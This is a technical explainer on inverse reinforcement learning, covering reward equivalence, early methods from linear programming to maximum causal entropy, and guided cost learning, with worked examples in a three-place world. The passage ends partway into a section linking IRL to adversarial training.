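# Reward functions learned by inverse reinforcement learning, and how they are compared and chosen

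## Rewards, demonstrations, and when two rewards amount to the same thing

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It takes a record of behaviour, such as a person's routes across a city, and produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The function is chosen so that the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to revealed preference in economics, where an observer infers people's preferences from their choices. Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to express as a formula.

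Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so someone still has to check the one an IRL algorithm returns by comparing it with the correct reward, if that is available, or with other candidates. This comparison is difficult because reward functions with entirely different values can represent the same goal in practice. It is also possible for two reward functions to lead to identical behaviour until the environment changes.

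### States, policies and returns

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for good behaviour. At each step the agent is in some *state*, its situation at that moment, and takes an *action*. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition from state s, through action a, to next state s′. A *policy* sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each state.

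The *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each further step into the future, so the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … have the *return* r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The *value function* of a policy gives its expected return from each state. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. The *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return.

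A world with three places, A, B and C, can illustrate most of these ideas. At each step the agent moves to any of the three, including the one it is already in, and the move always succeeds. Arriving at A gives a reward of 2, arriving at B gives 1 and arriving at C gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. This reward function, written (2, 1, 0), is the reference reward, meaning the one treated as correct. An agent that always picks A gets a total discounted reward of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Always picking B gives 10, and always picking C gives 0. An agent that goes to C once and then always picks A gets 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

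*Regret* measures how much reference reward an agent loses by acting on some other reward. It is the best possible return under the reference reward minus the return that the agent's policy gets under that same reward. An agent that settles on B has a regret of 10.

### What the inferred reward is for

In IRL, the reward function is unknown, and the algorithm is given a demonstrator's policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded runs. It has to find a reward function as similar as possible to the demonstrator's. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. They intended IRL for acquiring a skill from someone who has it and for finding out what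 reward a natural system is optimising.

For the first use, the reward is only a means to good behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expert who shows a robot some fast routes across a city. A robot that memorises the expert's turns has no guidance at an intersection the expert never passed, but one that infers a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan its own routes. If those routes are good, it doesn't matter whether the expert cared about speed limits as such. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. The guarantee assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features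 that the algorithm can observe.

For the second use, the reward is itself the result, so an incorrect reward is a failure even if the resulting policy performs well. Skalse and Abate mainly have this use in mind.

In the three-place world, suppose the demonstrator always goes to A. This is optimal under the reference reward (2, 1, 0) and under a swapped reward, (2, 0, 1), which ranks C above B. It is also optimal under the zero reward (0, 0, 0), because every policy then has the same return. More demonstrations will not help distinguish these rewards, since the demonstrator will go to A every time.

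The swapped reward is good enough for copying the demonstrator, because an agent trained on it also goes to A. The zero reward fits the demonstrated behaviour but is useless even for copying, because it scores all behaviour equally. Copying therefore requires a reward that singles out the demonstrated behaviour, though it need not be the demonstrator's own reward.

Now suppose A closes. The best remaining policy is to go to B at every step, for a return of 10. An agent trained on the swapped reward goes to C instead and earns 1 less per step, for a total loss of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the entire gap between the best and worst remaining policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives this example without the numbers, and its agent also ends up in the place its user likes least. Whether a wrong reward is good enough therefore depends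 on the agent acting in much the same world as the demonstrator, and what the demonstrator wanted matters when the learned reward is to be used in a changed world.

### Changes that leave the policy ordering alone

Some differences between rewards never matter, at least in a given environment. The simplest is positive scaling. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

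Potential shaping is less obvious and came out of a practical problem. Rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task make learning slow, so engineers add bonuses for progress, but these bonuses can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a toy version, without discounting, in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together give +1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them for ever.

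The repair is to charge for going back exactly what the agent received for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, did this by assigning a number Φ(s), a *potential*, to each state and adding the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the cycling example, the bonus is then +3 for the step forward and −3 for the step back, so the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

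The cancellation works over any path, however long. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the extra terms add up, with discounting, to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the matching term in the third, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Klassen notes that this shift is the same for every policy, optimal or not, so shaping also preserves the near-optimal policies. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to the reward at each step and 10 to every return.

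A shaped reward can look nothing like the original. Suppose we double the reference reward and shape it with a potential of 10 on C and 0 on A and B, using a discount factor of 0.9. From A or B, the reward is now 4 for moving to A, 2 for moving to B and 9 for moving to C. From C, the same three moves give −6, −8 and −1. Moving to C from A gives the largest immediate reward, but an agent at A still does better by staying there. Its discounted return is 40 if it never leaves, and 9 − 5.4 + 32.4 = 36 if it moves to C, goes back and then stays at A. These returns are exactly twice the 20 and 18 under the reference. The match depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, shaping should add 9.9 for reaching C, but this reward adds only 9, so each visit to C would carry a small unintended penalty.

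The remaining change, *S′-redistribution*, alters the rewards for the different next states an action may lead to, but keeps their average the same for each state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) introduced the definition. For example, suppose a bus from A goes to B three times out of four and to C otherwise. The reference reward is 1 for reaching B and 0 for reaching C, an average of 0.75 per ride. A reward of 0 for B and 3 for C also averages 0.75. Because the agent chooses only its action and not the outcome, every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that never occur. In the original three-place world, where every move succeeds, this is the only change it allows.

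Skalse and Abate prove that, for given transition dynamics and a given discount factor, two reward functions produce the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

Only these changes to the reward preserve the ordering of policies, because a policy affects the return only through how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its transition, so it is linear in the frequencies. Two constraints limit the frequencies. Departures from a state must equal arrivals, discounted by one step, plus starts, and the dynamics fix the proportions in which an action leads to its various next states. A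 change to the reward that acts only on quantities fixed by these constraints adds the same amount to every policy's return. Potential shaping follows from the first constraint, and S′-redistribution from the second. Once these changes are factored out, two rewards order all policies the same way only if what remains of one is a positive multiple of what remains of the other.

Sharing a policy ordering is a stricter condition than ranking the places alike. The reward (2, 1.5, 0) also puts A above B above C, but it is not equivalent to the reference. Under the reference, tossing a coin at each step between A and C earns 1 per step on average, the same as always going to B. Under (2, 1.5, 0), always going to B earns more. Because the ordering covers policies that randomise, it depends on how much better one place is than another, not only on which is better.

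Sharing optimal policies is a much weaker condition. As long as A gives a reward of 2 and every other place gives less, going to A at every step is the only optimal policy, so the swapped reward meets it. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour can narrow the reward down no further than a set of rewards that share the same optimal policies.

The changes also differ in whether the equivalence holds when the environment changes. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics. Ng and colleagues showed that any other additive change can lead to worse policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. S′-redistribution is consistent with this result because it assumes that the dynamics are known and fixed. Two rewards that are equivalent in the environment where they were learned can therefore be far from equivalent in the one where they are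 used. For example, if the bus company reroutes every bus to C, the redistributed reward assigns 3 to a ride that is worth 0 under the reference.

### Why subtracting the numbers misleads

The Euclidean (L2) distance between two rewards can be large when they rank all policies identically and small when they rank them in opposite order, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the rewards on each transition. With R as the reference reward, R and 100R are about 383 apart over the nine possible moves in the three-place world, although they rank all policies identically. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R are less than 0.08 apart but rank all policies in opposite order, and an agent trained on −0.01R goes to C every time.

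The candidates from the example fare no better.

| Candidate | Reward for moving to A, B, C | L2 distance from the reference | Choice while A is open | Choice once A closes | Regret once A closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled and shaped copy | 4, 2, 9 from A or B; −6, −8, −1 from C | 17.8 | A | B | 0 |
| Zero reward | 0, 0, 0 | 3.9 | any | any | 0 to 10 |
| Swapped reward | 2, 0, 1 | 2.4 | A | C | 10 |

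The only harmless candidate is the farthest from the reference, and the one certain to do the most damage is the nearest. Rescaling the rewards to a common size before subtracting would fix the problem for 100R but not for shaping, which can move two equivalent rewards arbitrarily far apart without changing the scale. A useful distance has to remove the shaping first, and the distances that researchers have proposed since 2020 begin with that step.

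## The first methods for inferring a reward, 2000 to 2010

An IRL method combines a model of the demonstrator's behaviour with a rule for choosing one reward when many fit. The methods that appeared between 2000 and 2010 differ in both. The earliest assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, while the later ones use its mistakes as evidence about what it wants.

### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

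In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for picking a reward from that set. Two require the demonstrator's complete policy, and the third works from recorded runs.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method for a finite number of states. Let r be a list with one reward per state, and let v be the list of values under the demonstrated policy. The matrix P\* holds the transition probabilities when the agent takes the demonstrated action in each state, and Pₐ holds those for some other action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

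v = r + γP\*v, which gives v = (I − γP\*)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrated policy is optimal if its action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, or P\*v ≥ Pₐv. Substituting for v gives

(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every other action a

The observer already has everything in this condition except r, which enters linearly. Each state and each alternative action therefore contribute one linear inequality.

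In the three-place world, the unknown rewards are r_A, r_B and r_C. For a demonstrator that always goes to A, being at A is worth 10r_A and being at B is worth r_B + 9r_A. The difference is r_A − r_B, so the condition reduces to r_A ≥ r_B and, by the same argument, r_A ≥ r_C. The reference reward (2, 1, 0), the swapped reward (2, 0, 1) and the zero reward all satisfy both inequalities.

To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell add up, over all states, the gap between the demonstrated action and the second-best one. They then subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and choose the reward with the highest score. The gap rules out constant rewards, under which every action ties, and the penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. They also have to cap the size of each reward, because doubling a reward doubles its gaps. The result is a linear program,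 a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

With a cap of 1, the score in the three-place world is

3(r_A − max(r_B, r_C)) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B| + |r_C|)

The solution depends on λ:

| Penalty weight λ | Reward for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| below 1.5 | 1, −1, −1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| above 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The rule gives B and C equal rewards at every setting. Only the better of the two affects the gap, so lowering one below the other increases the penalty without widening the gap. If A closes, the reward (1, 0, 0) gives an agent trained on it no basis for choosing between B and C, and the agent's regret can be anywhere from 0 to 10. Treating missing evidence as indifference is a reasonable default, but the demonstrator did not express that indifference.

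Zhu and colleagues derive the critical penalty (3 in this example) above which the method selects the zero reward. They suggest searching for a value just below it to get the simplest reward that still explains something. They tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where a random reward would score about 0, and its optimal policy matched the true optimal policy in 94 per cent of states. Since the constraints force the demonstrated policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, a second action is presumably equally good in the other 6 per cent.

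The assumption of perfect behaviour makes the method fragile. If the demonstrator goes to C even once, an observer who assumes this must conclude that C is as good as A. One trip to B and one to C would make all three inferred rewards equal, so the observer would learn nothing about which place the demonstrator prefers. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar failure with laboratory animals that pursue a series of subgoals. No single interesting reward makes the whole sequence optimal, so the program is likely to return zero everywhere. They solve this by cutting the record into stretches and fitting a separate reward to each.

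### Matching the demonstrator's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng get their performance guarantee by comparing features rather than rewards. They describe each state by a list of features φ(s), which are numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate, for example, whether a car is in the right-hand lane. They write the true reward as a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy, so its expected return is w·μ.

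Suppose the three-place world has one feature for arrivals at each of A, B and C. Always going to A gives μ = (10, 0, 0), and always going to B gives (0, 10, 0). Under the reference weights (2, 1, 0), the returns are 20 and 10, as before.

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return for any weights. If their feature expectations are within ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1. The argument doesn't require an optimal demonstrator, but a learner that matches a mediocre demonstrator will earn only about the same return.

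The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, train an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is an inverse reinforcement learning step because it infers a candidate reward that would explain why the demonstrator behaves differently from the policies found so far. At the end, a person can inspect the collected policies and choose one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that the average feature counts match the demonstrator's.

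The guarantee constrains the reward very little, as running the algorithm in the three-place world shows. Suppose the first policy always goes to B. The demonstrator's feature expectations differ from that policy's by (10, −10, 0), so step 2 gives weights of (0.71, −0.71, 0). These weights rank C above B. Their optimal policy always goes to A, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. Starting from a policy that always goes to C gives (0.71, 0, −0.71), which happens to be the reference reward, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Starting from a policy that picks places at random gives (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), which ties B and C. All three runs end with the same correct behaviour, but the arbitrary starting policy determines how the reward ranks the places that the demonstrator never visits.

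The same thing happened in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm's driving looked like the demonstration in each case. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The weights learned for this style penalise the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28), although the driver never used either. Abbeel and Ng say that most of the weights make intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

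In a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, the method needed only a few recorded runs to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions directly. The theoretical guarantee requires many more runs, about 100,000 for 64 features, to come within 10 per cent of the largest possible return with 95 per cent confidence. This number depends on the number of features, not the number of states, so the approach suits large environments that can be described with few features.

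### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Real demonstrators go to C now and then. The standard way to allow for this is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

exp(Q\*(s, a)/T)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and T is the *temperature*. A demonstrator with a temperature near zero almost always picks the best action, and one with a very high temperature picks almost at random.

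Wherever the agent moves, it can go to A on every later step, so under the reference reward the future is worth 18 in each case and cancels out. At temperature 1, that leaves weights of exp(2) = 7.39 for A, exp(1) = 2.72 for B and exp(0) = 1 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum gives choice probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An observer can work back from the probabilities to the rewards, up to an added constant. The logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and adding 2.41 to each gives (2, 1, 0). The observer can't recover the constant, but it doesn't affect the ordering of policies. Unlike the perfect demonstrator's choices, this demonstrator's choices show how much it prefers B to C, because it goes to B nearly three times as often.

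The calculation assumes that the reward depends only on where the agent arrives. Without that restriction, shaped copies of the reward fit the record equally well, a limit that later work made precise. The calculation also needs a record that contains enough mistakes to be counted, and a more skilled demonstrator makes fewer of them, so the record has to be longer. At a temperature of 0.2, the demonstrator goes to B about once in 150 moves and to C about once in 22,000.

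Most importantly, the demonstrator's mistakes must be of the kind the method assumes. Getting the temperature wrong only rescales the inferred reward. But if the demonstrator goes to A nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the three places uniformly at random, it visits B and C equally often. The logarithms of those frequencies then give B and C the same reward, even though the demonstrator may strongly prefer B. Errors from a wrong noise model became a research subject of their own after 2018.

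### A probability for every reward

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used the Boltzmann model to infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability assigned to each reward before seeing any behaviour. Following Bayes' theorem, the observer multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the *posterior*. The number α = 1/T represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's skill.

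Suppose the reference, the swapped reward and the zero reward are the only possibilities and are equally likely at first. The demonstrator makes ten moves, seven to A, two to B and one to C. With α = 1, the posterior probabilities are 0.70 for the reference, 0.26 for the swapped reward and 0.04 for the zero reward. After a hundred moves in the proportions 67, 24 and 9, the reference is about three million times as likely as the swapped reward. If all the moves are to A, however, the reference and the swapped reward stay exactly tied. The posterior shows this tie, whereas the linear program would have returned one reward with no indication of uncertainty.

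The prior serves the same purpose as Ng and Russell's size penalty. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no expectations, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states are likely to have negligible rewards. For planning tasks with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta distribution, which concentrates on very low and very high values. They prove that, when the demonstrator is optimal and its policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The logarithm of that prior is a penalty on the absolute size of the rewards, so the size penalty in the linear program is also an assumption about which rewards are likely.

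Anyone who needs a single reward can take the posterior average, which has the smallest expected squared error. The most probable reward is less representative when the posterior has several separate peaks. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the optimal policy for the average reward also has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. After the ten moves above, the average is about (1.92, 0.70, 0.26), and an agent trained on it would go to B if A closed. When the reference and the swapped reward are tied, the average rates B and C equally, so someone who looks only at the average can't tell whether the demonstrator is indifferent between them or has an unknown preference.

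Computing the posterior exactly is rarely feasible, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves at random between neighbouring rewards on a grid and accepts or rejects each move based on the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Scoring a reward requires its optimal policy, which takes a lot of computation to find from scratch, so PolicyWalk keeps the current policy and updates it only when a move makes some other action better. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof treats the normalising factor in the likelihood as a constant, although this factor varies with the reward if the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

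In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method had lower losses than Ng and Russell's, measured either by the return lost by the learned policy or by the less informative L2 distance from the true reward. One of the simulated demonstrators had not finished learning the task, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann rule, so the results suggest some tolerance for a wrong noise model. In a further experiment on simulated adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, a prior that reflected this beat the uninformed ones.

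Scale is the main obstacle for Bayesian IRL. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as small environments with discrete states. Methods based on maximum entropy had worked in much more complex environments.

### Maximum entropy over whole paths

When the demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies match its feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's feature matching offers no principle for choosing between them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider all the distributions over paths that match the feature counts and choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. This distribution favours some paths over others only as far as the feature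 counts require.

If every action has a certain outcome, the solution is

P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z(θ)

where f lists the features the path collects, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal total reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The weights that satisfy the matching condition are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. If f̃ is the demonstrator's average feature count, the average log-probability of its paths is

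L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The gradient of the first term with respect to θ is f̃. For the second, differentiating log Z gives the sum of exp(θ·f)·f over all paths, divided by Z. Since exp(θ·f)/Z is the probability of a path, this is the average feature count that the model predicts. Hence

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path)·f

which is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's. Learning consists of raising the weight on any feature that the demonstrator collects more often than the model predicts, and lowering it in the opposite case. L has no local peaks to get stuck on when outcomes are certain. At its maximum the two sets of counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds.

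For the noisy demonstrator in the three-place world, the counts per move are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Weights of (0, 0, 0) predict a third for each place, so the first gradient is (0.33, −0.09, −0.24). Repeated small steps lead to (1, 0, −1), which is the reference reward minus 1. For the perfect demonstrator, the first gradient is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). The weight on A then grows without limit as the predicted probability of every other move approaches zero. B and C stay tied, as they do in the linear program.

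The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so there are too many to list. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the path, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the ways the path can continue after each action. These sums give the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state, and from these the expected feature counts.

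Applying the exponential to paths rather than single actions changes the predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. A Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good options at the first junction, so the separate route gets a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. On the way back, the roads branch in different places and the percentages change. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third in both directions. But if the city builds a near-duplicate of one route, the predicted share of drivers using that pair rises from a third to a half, which is odd because the duplicate gives them no real alternative.

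### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and removed the roughly 30 per cent that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips.

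The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turns. All trips shared the same weights, whatever their destination. For each test trip, the model was given the start and destination and predicted the route. The comparison included a model that always predicts the fastest route, a 2006 method called maximum margin planning, and a model that applies the Boltzmann rule to single actions, as Ramachandran and Amir do.

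| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann actions, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann actions, cheapest path under the learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

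The maximum entropy model was best on all three measures, by statistically significant margins. Its lead in matched distance over the path with the lowest Boltzmann cost was only about one percentage point, and predicting the fastest route already matched 72 per cent. The log-probabilities differed more. On a typical trip, the maximum entropy model gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann action model did.

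Because trips had many different destinations, the learned weights had to work on planning problems other than the ones they came from, which is a stronger test than repeating the demonstrated behaviour. But it still tests only prediction. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the study can't show whether the learned costs, which include a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment, are what the drivers care about or only a good summary of where they go.

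### When outcomes depend on chance

The 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues suits road networks because a driver's choice of turn determines which road they take. For environments with uncertain outcomes, they multiplied the probability of each path by the probabilities of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer use the example of a risky shortcut to show that this approximation can attribute reckless behaviour to the demonstrator.

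Suppose a safe road gives a return of 1, and a shortcut gives 3 or −3 with equal chances. The shortcut is worth 0 on average. The path formula gives the safe road a weight of exp(1) = 2.7. It gives the shortcut 0.5 × exp(3) + 0.5 × exp(−3) = 10.1, almost all of which comes from the good outcome. Under this model, the demonstrator therefore takes the shortcut 79 per cent of the time, as if it could choose the shortcut's outcome. An observer who trusts this model and sees a sensible demonstrator avoid the shortcut will underestimate how much the demonstrator likes the prize or overestimate how much it fears the loss.

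Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring entropy differently. *Causal entropy* adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen by then, so the outcome of a gamble can't influence the decision to take it. Maximising causal entropy while matching the feature counts leads to these equations, here with discounting:

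Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

If we replace the log of the summed exponentials with a plain maximum, the first two lines become the standard equations for an optimal policy. With the log, V is a "soft" maximum, which is also higher when a state has several good options. Q averages over outcomes, so the shortcut gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, and under the model the demonstrator takes it 27 per cent of the time. When outcomes are certain, the model is the same as the path model of 2008.

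The gradient keeps the same form. The log-probability of an action is Q − V. When we add these log-probabilities along a run, with discounting, each later V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and on average the two cancel, much as the potentials do in potential shaping. This leaves the demonstrator's expected return minus the soft value of the starting state. The gradient of the first term is the demonstrator's feature counts, and the gradient of the second is the model's feature counts. Gleave and Toyer note that this derivation also works for rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, although the original justification based on matching counts no longer applies.

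Ziebart and colleagues also give a formal argument for preferring causal entropy. They prove that no other model has a smaller worst-case prediction error across all behaviour consistent with the feature counts and the environment's dynamics. The error is measured by the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actions taken. The guarantee applies to predictions of behaviour in the environment where the data came from, and the reward is only used to make those predictions.

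Their experiments in simulation support this. From five noisy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, the method learned a cost function whose optimal controller often did better than the attempts, while maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the attempts optimal. In a pursuit game with three players on a four-by-four grid, the method consistently predicted moves better than a model that treated chance in the older way. In a third test, which involved mechanics diagnosing a car that wouldn't start, it beat a model based on the frequency of past actions, even with a tenth of the training data.

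### Mistakes or private reasons

Economists had already derived the same equations from a different model. In *dynamic discrete choice* models, which date back to Rust's work in 1987, the agent always picks the best option, but each option's reward includes a random amount that only the agent can see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model and maximum causal entropy IRL are identical when the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with matching scale and an average of zero. The same reward then produces the same choice probabilities in both models, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

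Both accounts lead to the inferred reward (2, 1, 0), but they describe the demonstrator very differently. In the three-place world, an agent that goes to C through carelessness earns about 1.6 per step on average, and an assistant that always takes it to A raises this to 2. If the agent instead goes to C when it has a private reason to, its choices are worth about 2.4 per step, and the same assistant makes it worse off.

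## Rewards represented by neural networks, from 2016

Ziebart and colleagues could fit a reward to taxi routes because they had a complete map of the roads and a list of 22 features to weigh. Neither is available for a robot arm learning to pour from a cup, because nobody can list in advance where every motor command leads, and it is hard to say which features of the motion make a good pour. From 2016, researchers replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable parameters that takes in the robot's state directly, and they replaced the map with trial runs. Both changes make it harder to know whether a learned reward is right, because a network can fit the same demonstrations in far more ways than a weighted sum can, and trial runs cover only a small part of what might happen.

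### Guided cost learning

The maximum entropy model gives a path with total reward R the probability exp(R)/Z, and computing the normalising sum Z exactly requires the transition dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, instead estimated it from paths that the robot had tried. (They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) If the robot's policy produces a path with probability q, then

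Z ≈ the average of exp(R)/q over the sampled paths

Dividing by q corrects for the policy taking some paths more often than others. The estimate is right on average for any policy that has some chance of taking every path, but it can vary widely from one set of samples to another. For a single move in the three-place world, Z is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.1. Suppose the policy goes to C 98 per cent of the time and to A and B 1 per cent each. Each visit to C contributes 1.02 to the average and each visit to A contributes 739. Ten samples will probably all be visits to C, which gives an estimate of about 1. The ideal policy takes each path with probability proportional to exp(R), because every sample then contributes exactly 11.1, but those are the model's own path probabilities, and calculating them requires Z.

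Guided cost learning approaches the ideal policy gradually:

1. Run the current policy and add its paths to a pool.
2. Adjust the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, using the pool to estimate Z.
3. Improve the policy a little on the new reward, with a bonus for randomness, and go back to step 1.

Earlier methods solved a whole reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, whereas this one only adjusts the policy as the reward changes. Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the pool of samples, because with small batches the objective often diverged to infinity without them. To limit the network's freedom, they penalised rewards that change unevenly along a path and rewards that drop as a demonstration proceeds. The second penalty assumes that the task consists of getting steadily closer to some target.

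The experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person guided the arm by hand. The robot placed a dish in a rack every time and poured almonds into a cup successfully in 84.7 per cent of trials. An older method that samples from a fixed distribution succeeded in none of the dish trials and 10 per cent of the pouring trials. With a simpler reward, built without the network's hidden layers, the robot never poured successfully.

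These success rates are for policies trained on the new dish or cup position while the reward was still being learned. Finn and colleagues also froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it. The dish task still succeeded every time, but pouring fell to 34 per cent. They concluded that for complex skills the learned costs explain the demonstrations "only locally", and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is a good solution when the aim is to get almonds poured, but it doesn't show what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

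### The link to adversarial training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. A generator produces imitations of real data, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. If real samples have probability p and the generator produces them with probability q, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = p/(p + q)

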